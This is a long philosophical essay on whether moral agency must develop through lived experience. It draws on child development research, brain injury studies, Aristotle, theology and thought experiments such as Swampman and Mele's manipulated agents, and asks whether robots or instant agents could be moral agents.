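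This is roughly what we would expect from premise 3. A boy pulls his sister's hair, she screams, his mother objects, and after this happens enough times he stops. Mothers also tend to give more direct commands and compromise less about harm than about mess or danger, so the boy gets a particularly clear signal.

*Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a long-term study, also fits this picture. Researchers held birthday parties for one-year-olds in a laboratory and watched how they treated each other. Half the infants offered toys to others, 43% tugged at another infant's toy, and 20% used bodily force, mostly pushing or pulling. Infants who did more of one tended to do slightly more of the others, perhaps because all three were ways of being sociable.

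By age two and a half, the average score for bodily force had fallen by 71% among the girls and 87% among the boys. Offering toys had fallen by only 30% and 28%, and tugging at toys by 7% and 23%. Bodily force, the response that hurts people, had fallen much more than the other two, so the children weren't just leaving each other alone.

This doesn't show that other people's reactions caused the change. Over the same period children learn to talk, get better at controlling themselves and understand more about what others feel, and any of these might make them hit less. Nobody is going to run a proper test, because researchers would have to let one group of infants hit people who never reacted.

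The stages also overlap more than the essayist suggests. Monograph Matters, a website about research on child development, points out that helping and hitting both increase during the second year, so children don't finish trying out responses before they start choosing good ones.

Children also reject some actions they have never tried. By about three, they judge that hurting people is wrong, though hardly any of them have seriously injured anyone.

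### When children become moral agents

Whether these toddlers make moral choices depends on what moral choice requires. Nailer distinguishes two grades of moral agency and uses studies of children to estimate when each begins.

Basic moral agency is the ability to have desires about other people's mental states. A toddler who wants her crying brother to feel better has such a desire. Nailer, adapting a framework from the psychologist Josef Perner, argues that the toddler must be able to use more than one mental model of a situation. She has her own view of the room, but she also needs some idea of how her brother feels, which she can't see directly.

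Pretend play is one sign of this ability, because a child who talks into a banana has to keep track of both the banana and the imaginary phone. It usually appears between 12 and 18 months. Another sign is recognising oneself in a mirror. To test this, experimenters secretly mark the child's face, let her look in a mirror and watch whether she touches the mark. Children in one study, who were tested every three months, tended to pass between 18 and 21 months. Nailer tentatively concludes that basic moral agency develops at around 18 months, and certainly not before 15. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed versions of the mirror test, so he thinks they might have basic moral agency too.

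Flexible moral agency is the ability to guide one's behaviour by beliefs about which actions are desirable. It allows people to justify what they do and to work on becoming better. Nailer argues that it requires understanding what a representation is, including that it can be wrong. The usual test of this understanding is a story in which a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Younger children say he will look for it in the drawer. Nailer cites an analysis of many studies in which half of the answers were correct at three years and eight months.

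Self-control improves at about the same age. In one game, children had to obey a toy elephant but ignore a toy bear. Children who had just turned three tended to obey both, while those a few months older got it right 76% of the time. Nailer compares this to a child who wants to keep a toy but holds back that desire so her sibling can have it. He concludes that flexible moral agency starts no earlier than about three and a half.

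Both ages are open to dispute. In experiments that measure where infants look instead of asking them questions, infants as young as 15 months seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. Nailer doubts that they understand these beliefs, partly because the larger studies have found smaller effects. The age of 18 months requires Nailer to assume that concern for others arrives at about the same time as the other abilities, but a child can recognise herself in a mirror without caring about anyone else. Aristotle, who thought that young people lack the experience needed for practical wisdom, would have set a much later age for a complete moral agent.

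Nailer's conditions concern only what a child can do now, but the delays he mentions in some children can help test premise 3. Deaf children of hearing parents often take much longer to pass false-belief tests, while deaf children whose parents sign fluently generally don't. The children with the delay have had as many chances as anyone to grab toys and hit people, but many of them have missed conversation about what people think and want.

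### Frontal injuries in childhood and adulthood

If children learn morality from the results of what they do, a child who can't learn from those results should grow up with poor moral judgement. Steven Anderson and colleagues described two such people in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999). A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both injuries damaged the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which is involved in planning and in using emotion to make decisions.

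Both patients grew up in stable homes with parents who had been to college and siblings who did well. By their early twenties they had long records of lying, stealing and violent outbursts, and they showed no guilt. Each had a child and took little care of it. Their intelligence was normal, but punishment had never changed their behavior much.

The researchers had the two patients play a card game with four decks. In two of the decks, each card wins $100, but heavy penalties leave the player $250 behind after ten cards. In the other two, each card wins only $50, but the penalties are smaller and the player ends up $250 ahead. Healthy players gradually move to the safer decks, and they start to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky one. The patients kept choosing the risky decks and showed no such warning response.

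Adults who injure the same area also tend to make bad decisions, but the patients injured earlier in life differed in their moral reasoning. When they discussed moral dilemmas, they thought mainly about how to avoid punishment, as young children often do. Adults with later injuries usually still know the rules. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) described a successful accountant, known as EVR, who had a frontal tumour removed at 35. He later lost several jobs and went bankrupt, yet he answered questions about social and moral problems as well as healthy people do.

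Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Arrested development* (2014). They asked patients about simple situations in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or physically hurting another person. Patients injured during childhood or adolescence were more likely than healthy people to approve of the selfish action, while those injured as adults rejected it about as often as healthy people did.

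The researchers' explanation is that children acquire moral knowledge partly through emotional feedback. When a girl pushes her friend and the friend cries, she feels bad. The feeling returns when she is about to do it again, and over time she learns which kinds of action hurt people and why others object to them. If an early injury prevents her from connecting the bad feeling with the action, she may hear the rule many times without taking it in. EVR had learned these things before his operation, and he kept the knowledge even though his emotions no longer guided his decisions properly.

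This is the best evidence for the essayist's idea that awareness and varied responses together lead to moral choice. But it also shows that varied responses aren't enough. Anderson's patients had lied, stolen and been violent far more than most people ever are, and had seen the results, but they learned very little. The problem was how the results affected them. A well-behaved child who feels awful after breaking one promise may learn more from it than they did from years of misconduct.

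Anderson's study had only two patients with early injuries, and Taber-Thomas's had fewer than ten. Injuries also differ in size and position, and teachers and other children treat a badly behaved child differently, which could affect what the child learns. The damaged area may be needed for making moral judgements as well as for learning to make them, and an adult might have developed other ways of making them before the injury. The contrast between early and late injury supports the emotional learning explanation, but studies of a few unusual patients can't rule out the others.

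Sweating before choosing a card shows that the body reacts to expected losses, but it doesn't show that the person feels uneasy. Someone who thinks that moral agency requires felt experience would still have to show that people learn from the feeling itself.

### People who have never felt pain

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. They can break a bone or burn a hand without noticing, so they lack the experience that seems most useful for understanding why hurting people is wrong. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006).

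The patients gave similar pain ratings to healthy people when researchers described various situations in words. They were also about as good at recognising pain from people's faces. But when they watched video clips of accidents in which the victim's reaction couldn't be seen or heard, on average they rated the accidents as less painful and felt less upset than the comparison group did, though the patients varied a lot. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about empathy judged the pain to be greater.

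A person can therefore know that others feel pain, and care about it, without having felt pain herself. She can learn which injuries hurt by watching people's faces and listening to what they say. Experience of pain would have helped the patients with the silent video clips, but those with enough sympathy could partly make up for not having it.

This counts against any version of premise 3 that requires an agent to have had the particular experience it spares someone else. It doesn't count against the weaker version, because these patients have felt many other things, such as loneliness and fear. Véliz could accept all of Danziger's results, since she allows people to extrapolate from one kind of suffering to another. Testing Semler's view would require a person who had never felt anything bad, and the study included no such person.

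### Autism, psychopathy and different kinds of concern

Philosophers in Hume's tradition often hold that moral concern grows out of empathy. Psychopathy seems to support this view. Psychopaths are typically callous and manipulative and feel little remorse, and people often explain this by saying that psychopaths don't share other people's feelings.

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that autism is a problem for the view that moral agency depends on empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet they may be very conscientious. An autistic man might not notice that his joke has upset a colleague, but when she tells him, he is sorry and wants to know how to avoid doing it again. A psychopath may see at once that she is upset and not care. Kennett argues that if difficulty with empathy prevented psychopaths from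 being moral agents, it should also prevent autistic people from being moral agents, but it doesn't. She concludes that moral agency depends most on a concern to do what one has reason to do, which is closer to Kant's view than to Hume's.

Victoria McGeer agrees that autistic people can be moral agents, but she doesn't think their agency comes from reason alone. In *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008), she suggests that their concern for rules and consistency often expresses a strong desire for order, which is as much a matter of feeling as sympathy is. She thinks human moral life draws on three kinds of concern: for other people, for one's place in a social group, and for how the world as a whole should be arranged. People rely on them to different degrees. Two women might return a lost wallet, one because she can't bear unfairness and the other because she pictures the owner's panic, and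 both may be acting morally.

Both arguments depend on a description of autism that many researchers and autistic people now reject. A person can have trouble reading someone's feelings and still share them once he knows what they are. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) measured brain responses to another person's pain and found that weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, and not with autism itself. The sociologist Damian Milton (2012) argues that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people. If the man who upset his colleague is sorry because he feels for her, he is not an example of moral agency without empathy.

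That reply weakens Kennett's conclusion about what moral agency depends on. It does less to weaken the idea that people can learn morality in different ways, because the man may still have to work out or ask about things that others pick up without thinking. A study by James Blair (1996) also supports this idea. He asked autistic children about actions that hurt someone, such as hitting, and actions that only break a convention, such as talking in class. Most children say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be fine. The autistic children made this distinction too, including those who failed false-belief tests.

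Blair's result is also a difficulty for Nailer, who thinks that moral judgement requires the understanding that those tests measure. The children could distinguish hitting from talking in class even when both were against the rules. Nailer could say that they had a strong aversion to hitting and not a real belief that it was undesirable, but he would then have to explain what more a belief would involve.

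Psychopaths are harder to assess. In an earlier study, Blair (1995) found that ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals did not distinguish between the two kinds of action and called both equally wrong, perhaps to make a good impression on the staff. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tried to avoid this problem by telling 109 prisoners how many actions on a list most people considered wrong whatever the rules said, and asking them to pick those out. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. So psychopaths may know what counts as wrong and lack only the concern that would make it matter to them.

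If that is right, ordinary human development doesn't guarantee moral agency, since a man can grow up among decent people, try out many responses, learn which ones others condemn and still not care. But Kennett's and McGeer's arguments don't show that moral agency can exist without any earlier development. An autistic adult who depends on explicit rules has usually spent years learning them, often through painful mistakes.

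Everyone in these studies also has a human brain and a human childhood, which limits what the results can tell us about other ways of becoming a moral agent. For comparison, hearing children usually learn to read by matching letters to the sounds of words they already know, and being deaf makes this much harder. Yet some people who have been deaf from birth read very well, so people can learn to read without having heard speech. Similarly, emotional feedback may be just as important to how most people learn morality, and damage to it may be just as disruptive, but some beings might still come to act for moral reasons without it.

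## Virtue acquired by practice and virtue given ready-made

Aristotle argued in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, around 350 BCE, that people acquire moral virtues such as courage and justice through habituation, which means repeatedly acting as the virtue requires. Virtue requires more than moral agency, which is the essayist's subject. We can blame a coward for running away because he is a moral agent, even though he lacks courage. But if virtue has to come from practice, a being with ready-made responses could at best imitate it.

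### Becoming just by doing just acts

In book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that nobody is virtuous by nature. A stone falls by nature, and throwing it into the air ten thousand times won't train it to rise. People can learn to act well or badly, so nature gives them only a capacity, which practice develops. He contrasts virtue with sight, which we have before we use it. We become just by doing just acts, just as we become builders by building.

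Practice can also make people worse. Someone who keeps playing the lyre badly becomes a bad player, and someone who keeps giving way to fear becomes a coward. The habits we form when young therefore make "all the difference", as Aristotle puts it.

Aristotle disagrees with the essay's claim that a moral agent lives through a range of responses and then picks the best. On his view, a boy who runs away from half the things he ought to face gets practice at running away. He would do better to face them every time, with help from adults who already know that he should.

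Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts. This seems to require that they already be just, as writing grammatical Greek seems to require knowing grammar. He replies that a pupil may write a correct sentence by luck or because someone told him what to write, and is a grammarian only when he writes it from his own knowledge. Similarly, a girl whose father makes her share her cake does what a just person would do, but not yet in the way a just person would. For that, she has to know what she is doing, choose to share for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character.

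Aristotle thinks practice makes people virtuous by changing what they enjoy. A girl may share her cake with her brother grudgingly at first. If she keeps sharing, she may come to be glad that he has some, and Aristotle treats this sort of pleasure as a sign that the virtue has formed.

Snow (2023) argues that ordinary people often acquire virtues as a by-product of pursuing other goals, following practical advice or imitating people they admire. A father who only wants his daughter to get to sleep may become patient after putting her to bed a few hundred times. Curzer (2023) is less hopeful. He thinks habituation and teaching don't work very well or very often these days, partly because society changes too quickly and unpredictably for habits to form. He also thinks we need other ways to acquire virtue. None of these could do without practice if practice were part of the definition of virtue.

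Aristotle also thinks good habits are not enough without practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation. He observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians but don't seem to be practically wise. A clever teenager can quickly grasp the abstractions of mathematics, but practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to acquire. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is good for them.

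Some children seem kind or brave from birth. Aristotle calls this natural virtue and thinks animals have it too. Without practical wisdom it can do harm, just as a powerful man who can't see will fall heavily. A naturally generous boy might give a stranger his sister's coat. Full virtue combines good natural tendencies with practical wisdom.

### Whether the practice itself matters

None of this settles whether practice is part of virtue or only the way human beings get it. Aristotle sets three conditions for acting as a just person does. They concern the girl's knowledge, motives and character when she shares the cake, not her past. If she had somehow met all three on the first day of her life, she would have acted justly by his test.

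Aristotle gives the past a larger role when he discusses responsibility. He argues that people are partly responsible for their characters because their own actions formed them. A man who has thrown a stone can't call it back, but it was up to him whether to throw it. Similarly, an unjust man may be unable to stop being unjust simply by wishing, but the actions that made him unjust were up to him. This doesn't explain how anyone could be responsible for the habits he formed as a small child, when other people decided what he practised.

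The remark about mathematicians supports the developmental claim better, since it identifies something inexperienced people lack, which is knowledge of particular cases. Human beings get most of this knowledge from experience, but Aristotle had no reason to consider a being that got it in some other way.

### The transformation machine

Zagzebski (1996), in *Virtues of the Mind*, defines a virtue as a "deep and enduring acquired excellence" that combines a characteristic motive with reliable success in achieving its aim. By this definition, a virtue must be acquired over time. *On Virtue Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Alvarez-Abarejo, 2025) explains that Zagzebski distinguishes virtues from natural capacities because we don't praise people for what they have involuntarily. A virtue deserves praise because its possessor worked for it over time and could have developed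 the opposite trait.

Zagzebski tests this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a transformation machine that turns people into whatever sort of person they want to be. A dishonest man could plug himself in and come out honest a moment later. Nozick thought that nobody would use it because it "seems like cheating". Zagzebski doesn't think that such sudden changes produce virtue. *What a Virtue is* (2006), a blogger's notes on her book, quotes her remark that even conversion "does not produce instant virtue". Julia Annas takes a similar view in *Intelligent Virtue*. In a passage that MacIver (2021) quotes, she points out that Scrooge went on becoming compassionate after his change of heart on Christmas Eve.

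Alvarez-Abarejo compares using the machine to cheating in a university entrance exam. But a cheat doesn't know the material the exam tests. The man who comes out of the machine is more like a student who learned it all overnight from a miraculous pill and then answered every question herself. Other candidates might resent her, but she would pass because she knew the material.

Nozick suggests that the machine might supply willpower. Zagzebski replies that this would make a person morally strong without making her virtuous, because a virtuous person doesn't have the same temptations. That is a good objection to a machine that supplies only willpower, but a better machine would also change what the man wanted, so that he was no longer tempted to lie.

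Scrooge needed practice because he had decades of bad habits to lose and little idea how to treat people well. If a machine removed those habits and gave him that knowledge, he would need much less practice.

Alvarez-Abarejo also doubts that an installed trait would be deeply embedded, and compares it to a samurai sword made in a hurry. The sword might be brittle, but its owner could find out by testing it. A long record of conduct is a similar test. A woman who has been honest for thirty years, even when it hurt her badly, has given her friends good evidence that she won't lie to them next week. The man from the machine has no such record, so they would be sensible to watch him for a while, but he may be just as honest as she is.

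A rival view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ernest Sosa, is that a virtue may be "an innate ability or an acquired habit" as long as it reliably achieves some good. This is too broad for moral virtue, since Kant's shopkeeper reliably charges fair prices but does so out of self-interest. The encyclopedia's entry *Virtue Ethics* similarly says it would be reckless to call someone honest because of a few honest acts, especially without knowing her reasons for them. But we can require good motives and good judgement without requiring that they came from practice.

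Zagzebski's point about praise holds for one kind of credit. A man who built his house deserves credit for building it, and a neighbour who inherited an identical one doesn't. Similarly, a woman who overcame her cowardice deserves credit that a woman who was always brave does not. But if both women run into a fire to save a child, for the child's sake, they both deserve credit for the rescue.

### Right answers and moral understanding

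On the view of Alison Hills, whose list of abilities Semler uses, the machine would have to do more than supply correct answers to moral questions. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend she trusts. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts it.

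Suppose the friend is right and has good reasons. Hills allows that Eleanor could then know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor wouldn't understand why, so she couldn't explain it or work out whether the same objection applied to wearing leather. Hills thinks that if Eleanor gave up meat only because her friend said so, her action would lack moral worth. Eleanor is in much the same position as Aristotle's pupil, who writes a correct sentence because someone told him what to write.

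Relying on someone else's moral judgement can be sensible, as Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). A manager who knows that he favours his nephew may ask a colleague which of two employees deserves a promotion, and take her word for it. He already understands why fairness matters, and he asks because he wants to be fair. So Eleanor's problem is what she can't do for herself after she asks.

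Understanding is harder to pass on than answers. Eleanor's friend could also tell her the reasons, but she might memorise them without seeing how they support the conclusion. Hills compares understanding to practical know-how. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle just by hearing that it stays up when it is moving. A good teacher can still help by asking Eleanor about new cases and showing her where she goes wrong, so somebody else may contribute a great deal to her understanding.

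The transformation machine could change her abilities directly, without telling her anything. If she could then explain why eating meat was wrong and judge new cases correctly, she would have the abilities on Hills's list, none of which depends on how she got them. If the machine only filled her memory with verdicts, she would be stuck on any case it had left out, like an incomplete version of Block's conversation machine. A designer who wanted to make a being with moral understanding would therefore have to give it the ability to reach verdicts as well as the verdicts.

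### People made good from the start

Christian philosophers have long argued about a God who could give everyone virtue ready-made. If God is all-powerful and wholly good, it seems that he would prevent all evil, yet evil exists. A common answer is that God gave people free will and they misuse it. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, asked why God didn't make people who would always freely choose well. He argued that if someone can freely choose the good once, it is logically possible for them to do so every time. *The Problem of Evil and Modern Philosophy I* quotes his conclusion that God did not have to choose between making "innocent automata" and making free people who would sometimes go wrong.

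Alvin Plantinga replied in *The Free Will Defence* and developed his reply in later books. He agrees that someone might always freely choose well, but denies that God could guarantee it. On his view, a choice is free only if nothing beforehand settles it. Suppose a mayor would accept a certain bribe if offered it and left free to decide. God could prevent the offer or make the mayor refuse, but he couldn't make the mayor refuse freely. Plantinga suggests that perhaps everyone God could have created would likewise do at least one wrong thing if left free.

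Plantinga doesn't have to show that people really are like this. Mackie charged that God and evil can't both exist, so a possible reason for God to permit evil is enough to answer him. Lewis (1993) explains that Plantinga calls this kind of answer a defence and distinguishes it from a theodicy, which claims to know why God permits evil.

Mackie thought that choices that didn't come from a person's character would be random. If free choices can come from a settled character, God could presumably have given everyone a good one. Plantinga disagrees with him about what makes a choice free, but neither view requires the person to have had a childhood. What Plantinga calls significant freedom requires that the person could do wrong at the time, and someone who came into existence an hour ago could meet that condition. In the traditional story, Adam had no childhood, yet Christians have held him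 responsible for eating the fruit.

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), John Hick argues that human beings began as immature creatures who were meant to grow through their own choices in a world with real dangers and temptations. He calls this soul-making. In his view, someone who has become good by facing and mastering temptations is good in a richer and more valuable way than someone God created innocent or virtuous.

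Hick's claim that virtue acquired by practice is worth more than virtue given ready-made is about value, not about whether moral agency has to develop. A hand-carved chair may be worth more than a factory-made one, even though both work as chairs. Similarly, Hick could not compare the two kinds of goodness if the ready-made person had none.

Hick comes closer to denying that the ready-made person is free when he discusses her relationship with God. He allows that God could have made people who always freely treated each other well, but he compares their love for God to a patient's love for a hypnotist who had put him in a trance and told him to feel it. The comparison raises a serious doubt about whether anyone could make a being that freely loved its maker. It gives us no reason to doubt that a ready-made woman who pulled a boy out of a river did it for the boy's sake.

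It is also doubtful that goodness is always more valuable when it is hard to achieve. Mackie considers the idea that gradually overcoming evil is better than having good that was never threatened. Courage needs danger and sympathy needs suffering, but the same conditions also produce cowards and callous people. Mackie argues that anyone who thinks courage matters more than comfort should also think cowardice is worse than pain.

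Aristotle ranks a man who resists a strong desire to do wrong below one who has no such desire. We may admire the first man more for his effort, but few parents hope their daughter will want to torture cats so that she can learn to resist the desire.

### Characters formed before heaven

According to the traditional Christian view, people in heaven are free but cannot sin. Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, try to show how both could be true. They say that neither of them could torture an innocent child for a nickel, because they see no good reason to do it, and that this doesn't make them feel less free. They also describe Teresa, who might once have been willing to steal from a homeless shelter to pay for a luxurious holiday but has since become too generous and just to do it. They suggest that in heaven, people's characters rule out every wrong action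 in this way.

These people would still have choices. A woman might choose between singing in the choir and playing the harp, or between praying for all her descendants and praying for one friend. Pawl and Timpe call a choice morally relevant if the person is free to choose among options and one is better than another, even if none is wrong.

A person's past matters on this view because Pawl and Timpe, like Plantinga, think people aren't free if causes outside them settle everything they do. Teresa refuses freely because she formed her character through earlier choices that nothing had settled. Pawl and Timpe then imagine that God created a world that began with everyone already in heaven or hell. Its inhabitants would be exactly like the people in our world once they were in heaven or hell, but Pawl and Timpe say they wouldn't be free, because they had never formed their own characters.

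This is a historical condition, and it supports premise 5 more than anything in Hick does. But it doesn't require people to have tried out bad responses. Teresa must once have been free to steal from the shelter, but she need never have stolen anything. She could have formed her character by choosing well every time.

Pawl and Timpe's verdict on the imagined world is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their view. A woman there could still pray for everyone or for one friend, and nothing beforehand would determine which she did. That choice seems free, and it is morally relevant by their definition. So they have shown, at most, that she deserves no credit for never stealing.

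They also make an exception for God, whose character rules out sin although he never had to form it. They could justify this by saying that nobody else gave God his character. That distinction is reasonable, but it changes the objection to ready-made beings. The objection would now be that someone else decided what those beings would be like, as in manipulation cases, rather than that they had skipped a stage of development.

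Pawl and Timpe's account is close to an earlier one by James Sennett, who also held that people in heaven cannot sin because of the characters they freely formed on earth. In 2004 Yujin Nagasawa, Graham Oppy and Nick Trakakis objected to Sennett's version. They doubted that anyone dies with a character that rules out every wrong action, or that people's characters are shaped only by their own free choices. Pawl and Timpe answer that people might finish forming their characters in purgatory. In *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, Matheson (2017) argues that later actions can't get their freedom from earlier ones in the way Pawl and Timpe suppose. He proposes instead that people in heaven can sin.

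### Whether a robot could be virtuous

Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could in principle make the kind of wise judgement that Aristotle expected of a responsible adult. Their example is autonomous weapons, which would have to decide without human guidance.

In *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) argue that robots can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous. On their reading of Aristotle, virtue requires doing the right things with the right feelings and in the right way. A robot in a care home might notice that a widower has stopped eating and sit with him at lunch, as a kind nurse would. But they think a virtuous person also experiences the situation and her reasons for acting, and that those reasons have become part of who she is.

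*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, a later paper, agrees with them. It argues that AI systems lack the felt experience needed to act for the right reasons, so they would not be virtuous even if they behaved as a virtuous person would.

Constantinescu and Crisp are right that good behaviour isn't enough for virtue. But Semler disputes their further claim that nobody can act for the right reasons without felt experience. That claim has little to do with practice. If the robot in the care home felt nothing, sitting with a thousand widowers wouldn't change that. Nor would the objection apply to the robot if it had felt concern from its first day. *Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto, 2023) defends the possibility of virtuous robots.

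Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, raises an objection about practice, doubting that computers can form habits in the human sense. A person's behaviour becomes a habit only once it has slipped out of awareness and takes effort to notice. Breaking a habit such as smoking can be painful. A computer can store and reuse a pattern, but she sees little reason to think that changing the pattern would be anything like breaking a habit. She thinks people often change their moral views when something surprises them out of a habit. Machines would change theirs differently, and she fears that we might eventually be unable to understand them.

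That would be a good reason not to build such machines. But we might fail to understand a being that acts for moral reasons, as children often fail to understand their parents.

A machine might also need different virtues. *Virtue and Artificial Moral Intelligence* applies the human pattern to AI, describing how an agent acquires virtue in stages as it gains perception, imagination, foresight and control over what it does. *Virtues for AI* argues instead that AI systems differ so much from us that we need to work out new virtues for them. Courage, for example, partly means handling fear well, so a robot that felt no fear might not need it. But the robot could still deceive people, so it would need something like honesty.

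## Identical agents with different histories

According to premise 5 of the essayist's argument, a being that acquired a moral agent's capacities by the wrong route is not a moral agent. The best test of this premise would compare two beings that differ only in their pasts. Such pairs don't exist, so philosophers have imagined some.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, called the Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

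Davidson thought there was a difference between himself and Swampman, his replica. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes his conclusion that the replica "can't recognize anything", because it never came to know anything in the first place. He also didn't see how it could mean anything by the sounds it made, or have any thoughts. On his view, what people's thoughts are about depends partly on what they have encountered. Davidson can think about an old friend because he has met her, whereas Swampman hasn't met anyone.

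If Davidson is right, Swampman isn't a moral agent when it first appears, since nothing can act for a moral reason without thoughts. But what it lacks is a history of contact with the world, which it would start to acquire as soon as it walked out of the swamp. It could do that without trying out a range of responses or learning to prefer the kind ones. Dick's androids have been dealing with people and things for some time, so Davidson's argument gives the essayist no reason to exclude them from moral agency.

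Many philosophers also reject Davidson's conclusion. Suppose that on its way home Swampman sees a boy fall into a canal, jumps in and pulls him out. It is hard to believe that Swampman had no thought about the boy. Davidson could reply that this is to be expected, since Swampman behaves exactly like someone who has thoughts.

### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele avoids this difficulty with a story about two people who can certainly think. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, quote it from his 1995 book and use it to argue that robots can't be responsible for what they do. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Beth has thought about her values for years and believes that long days in the office would ruin the life she loves.

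Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so industrious, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any competing ones. Beth now loves working long hours. If she reflects on her new values, she approves of them, just as Ann approves of hers. In the version Cyr discusses in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Beth stays late one evening to review a manuscript for a journal.

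Mele judges that Ann is autonomous (roughly, self-governing) and that Beth isn't. Since the two women are now alike in every relevant way, he concludes that autonomy is "in some way history-bound" (quoted in Gudmunsen 2023, *Artificial Moral Agency*).

Many people agree with him about Beth. She had listened to the dean's arguments and rejected them, and the dean got what he wanted by bypassing her judgement. Her approval of her new values doesn't count for much, because the brainwashers also gave her the standards she uses to judge them. Ann's approval also rests on her own values, but nobody implanted those overnight.

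Some of this reaction may be anger at the dean, who did something terrible to Beth whether or not she is fully responsible for what she did afterwards. But most people who set that anger aside will probably still feel that Beth deserves less credit than Ann for staying late.

### Two kinds of historical condition

A historical condition can be negative or positive. A negative condition rules out certain pasts, such as one in which somebody replaced the agent's values. A positive condition requires a certain past, so an agent with no past can meet only negative conditions. Employers use both kinds when they ask for someone with no criminal record and three years' experience.

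Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends only a negative condition. His clearest cases are more extreme than Beth's. An exceptionally kind woman, who has worked hard to become kind, wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer and acts on them that morning. Mele holds that a person isn't responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
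2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators recently and suddenly reversed her values, without her consent and through no fault of hers.
4. Because of this, either she can't bring herself to do anything else, or she can do so only because of other values that they also implanted.

The developmental claim needs a positive condition, because it says that a moral agent must have lived through certain things. Beth's case can't support such a condition, because she met it. She was aware, responded to the world in many ways and chose her values after years of reflection, as the essayist requires. Her trouble came afterwards, when the brainwashers reversed those values. Mele's condition doesn't exclude an android that has had the same values since it was made, because it had no earlier values for anyone to reverse.

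Mele points out that anyone can turn his condition into a positive one by adding that the agent must have acted at least once before. But the manipulation cases don't support this addition, and it would mean that no possible being could be responsible for its first action.

### Agents with no past

Because of that consequence, philosophers who discuss history are interested in instant agents, imagined beings that come into existence with adult capacities and no past. Mele's example is Athena, who appears by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and who can drop any of her values whenever she likes. Mele argues that, other things being equal, nothing prevents these values from being her own from the start. He says that if Athena is possible, an agent doesn't need a past to be responsible. But he doesn't claim that she is possible, and if Davidson is right, she is impossible.

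Mele contrasts Athena with an agent whom a devil creates with values it can never give up. He thinks some of this agent's values are compelled, even though it had no earlier values for the devil to override. This doesn't help the essayist, because neither agent has a past. They differ in what they can do now, since only Athena can give up her values.

Mele also invented "minutelings", which avoid Davidson's objection. Technicians grow cloned human bodies and keep them unconscious for years. They then copy a real person's entire psychology, including apparent memories, into one of the bodies, which wakes up and lives for a minute at most. Mele thinks the minuteling can have beliefs and values because it got them indirectly from someone who acquired them in the normal way.

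Suppose a minuteling wakes up on a jetty with a lifebelt at its feet and sees a man drowning. It throws him the lifebelt because it wants him to live. The woman whose psychology it shares does the same thing on another jetty, for the same reason. It seems mean to give her credit and give the minuteling none, but Mele says he has no view on whether minutelings are responsible. He suggests that stories like this are hard to judge because they give a being with no history the kind of momentous decision we associate with adults. The first action a child is responsible for is usually something small, such as helping a friend find his shoes.

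A defender of the developmental claim could correctly say that the minuteling's capacities developed in somebody else. But the defender would then be giving up the requirement that the agent live through its own responses. If development in somebody else counts, a designer could give a new being the benefit of other people's pasts.

### The first responsible action

Real children also raise a problem about how responsibility begins. If people become responsible at some point, each of them is responsible for an action before she is responsible for any of her values. So a moral agent can't need to be responsible for the values she acts on. But a child has already done many things before the first action she is responsible for, so her case is compatible with a positive condition.

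Mele compares two small boys. Mickey is a nice child who is kind to a playmate, and this is arguably the first action he is responsible for. Mike is a rascal who would have been unkind, but manipulators gave him Mickey's values while he slept, so he is kind too. Mele is strongly inclined to say that Mike isn't responsible for being kind. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks that for agents like these it is "just dumb luck what values they start with", so it can't matter where the values came from.

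Mele replies that Mickey has already had some control over his values, because he has noticed the consequences of his actions and changed his behaviour. This comes close to premise 3. But by Mele's own account, Mickey's control wasn't enough to make him responsible for his values. Cyr therefore thinks this control can't make one boy responsible and the other not when they are otherwise alike. Mele also doesn't conclude from the boys' case that every agent needs such a past, and he leaves open whether an instant agent could be responsible for its first action.

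### Taking responsibility

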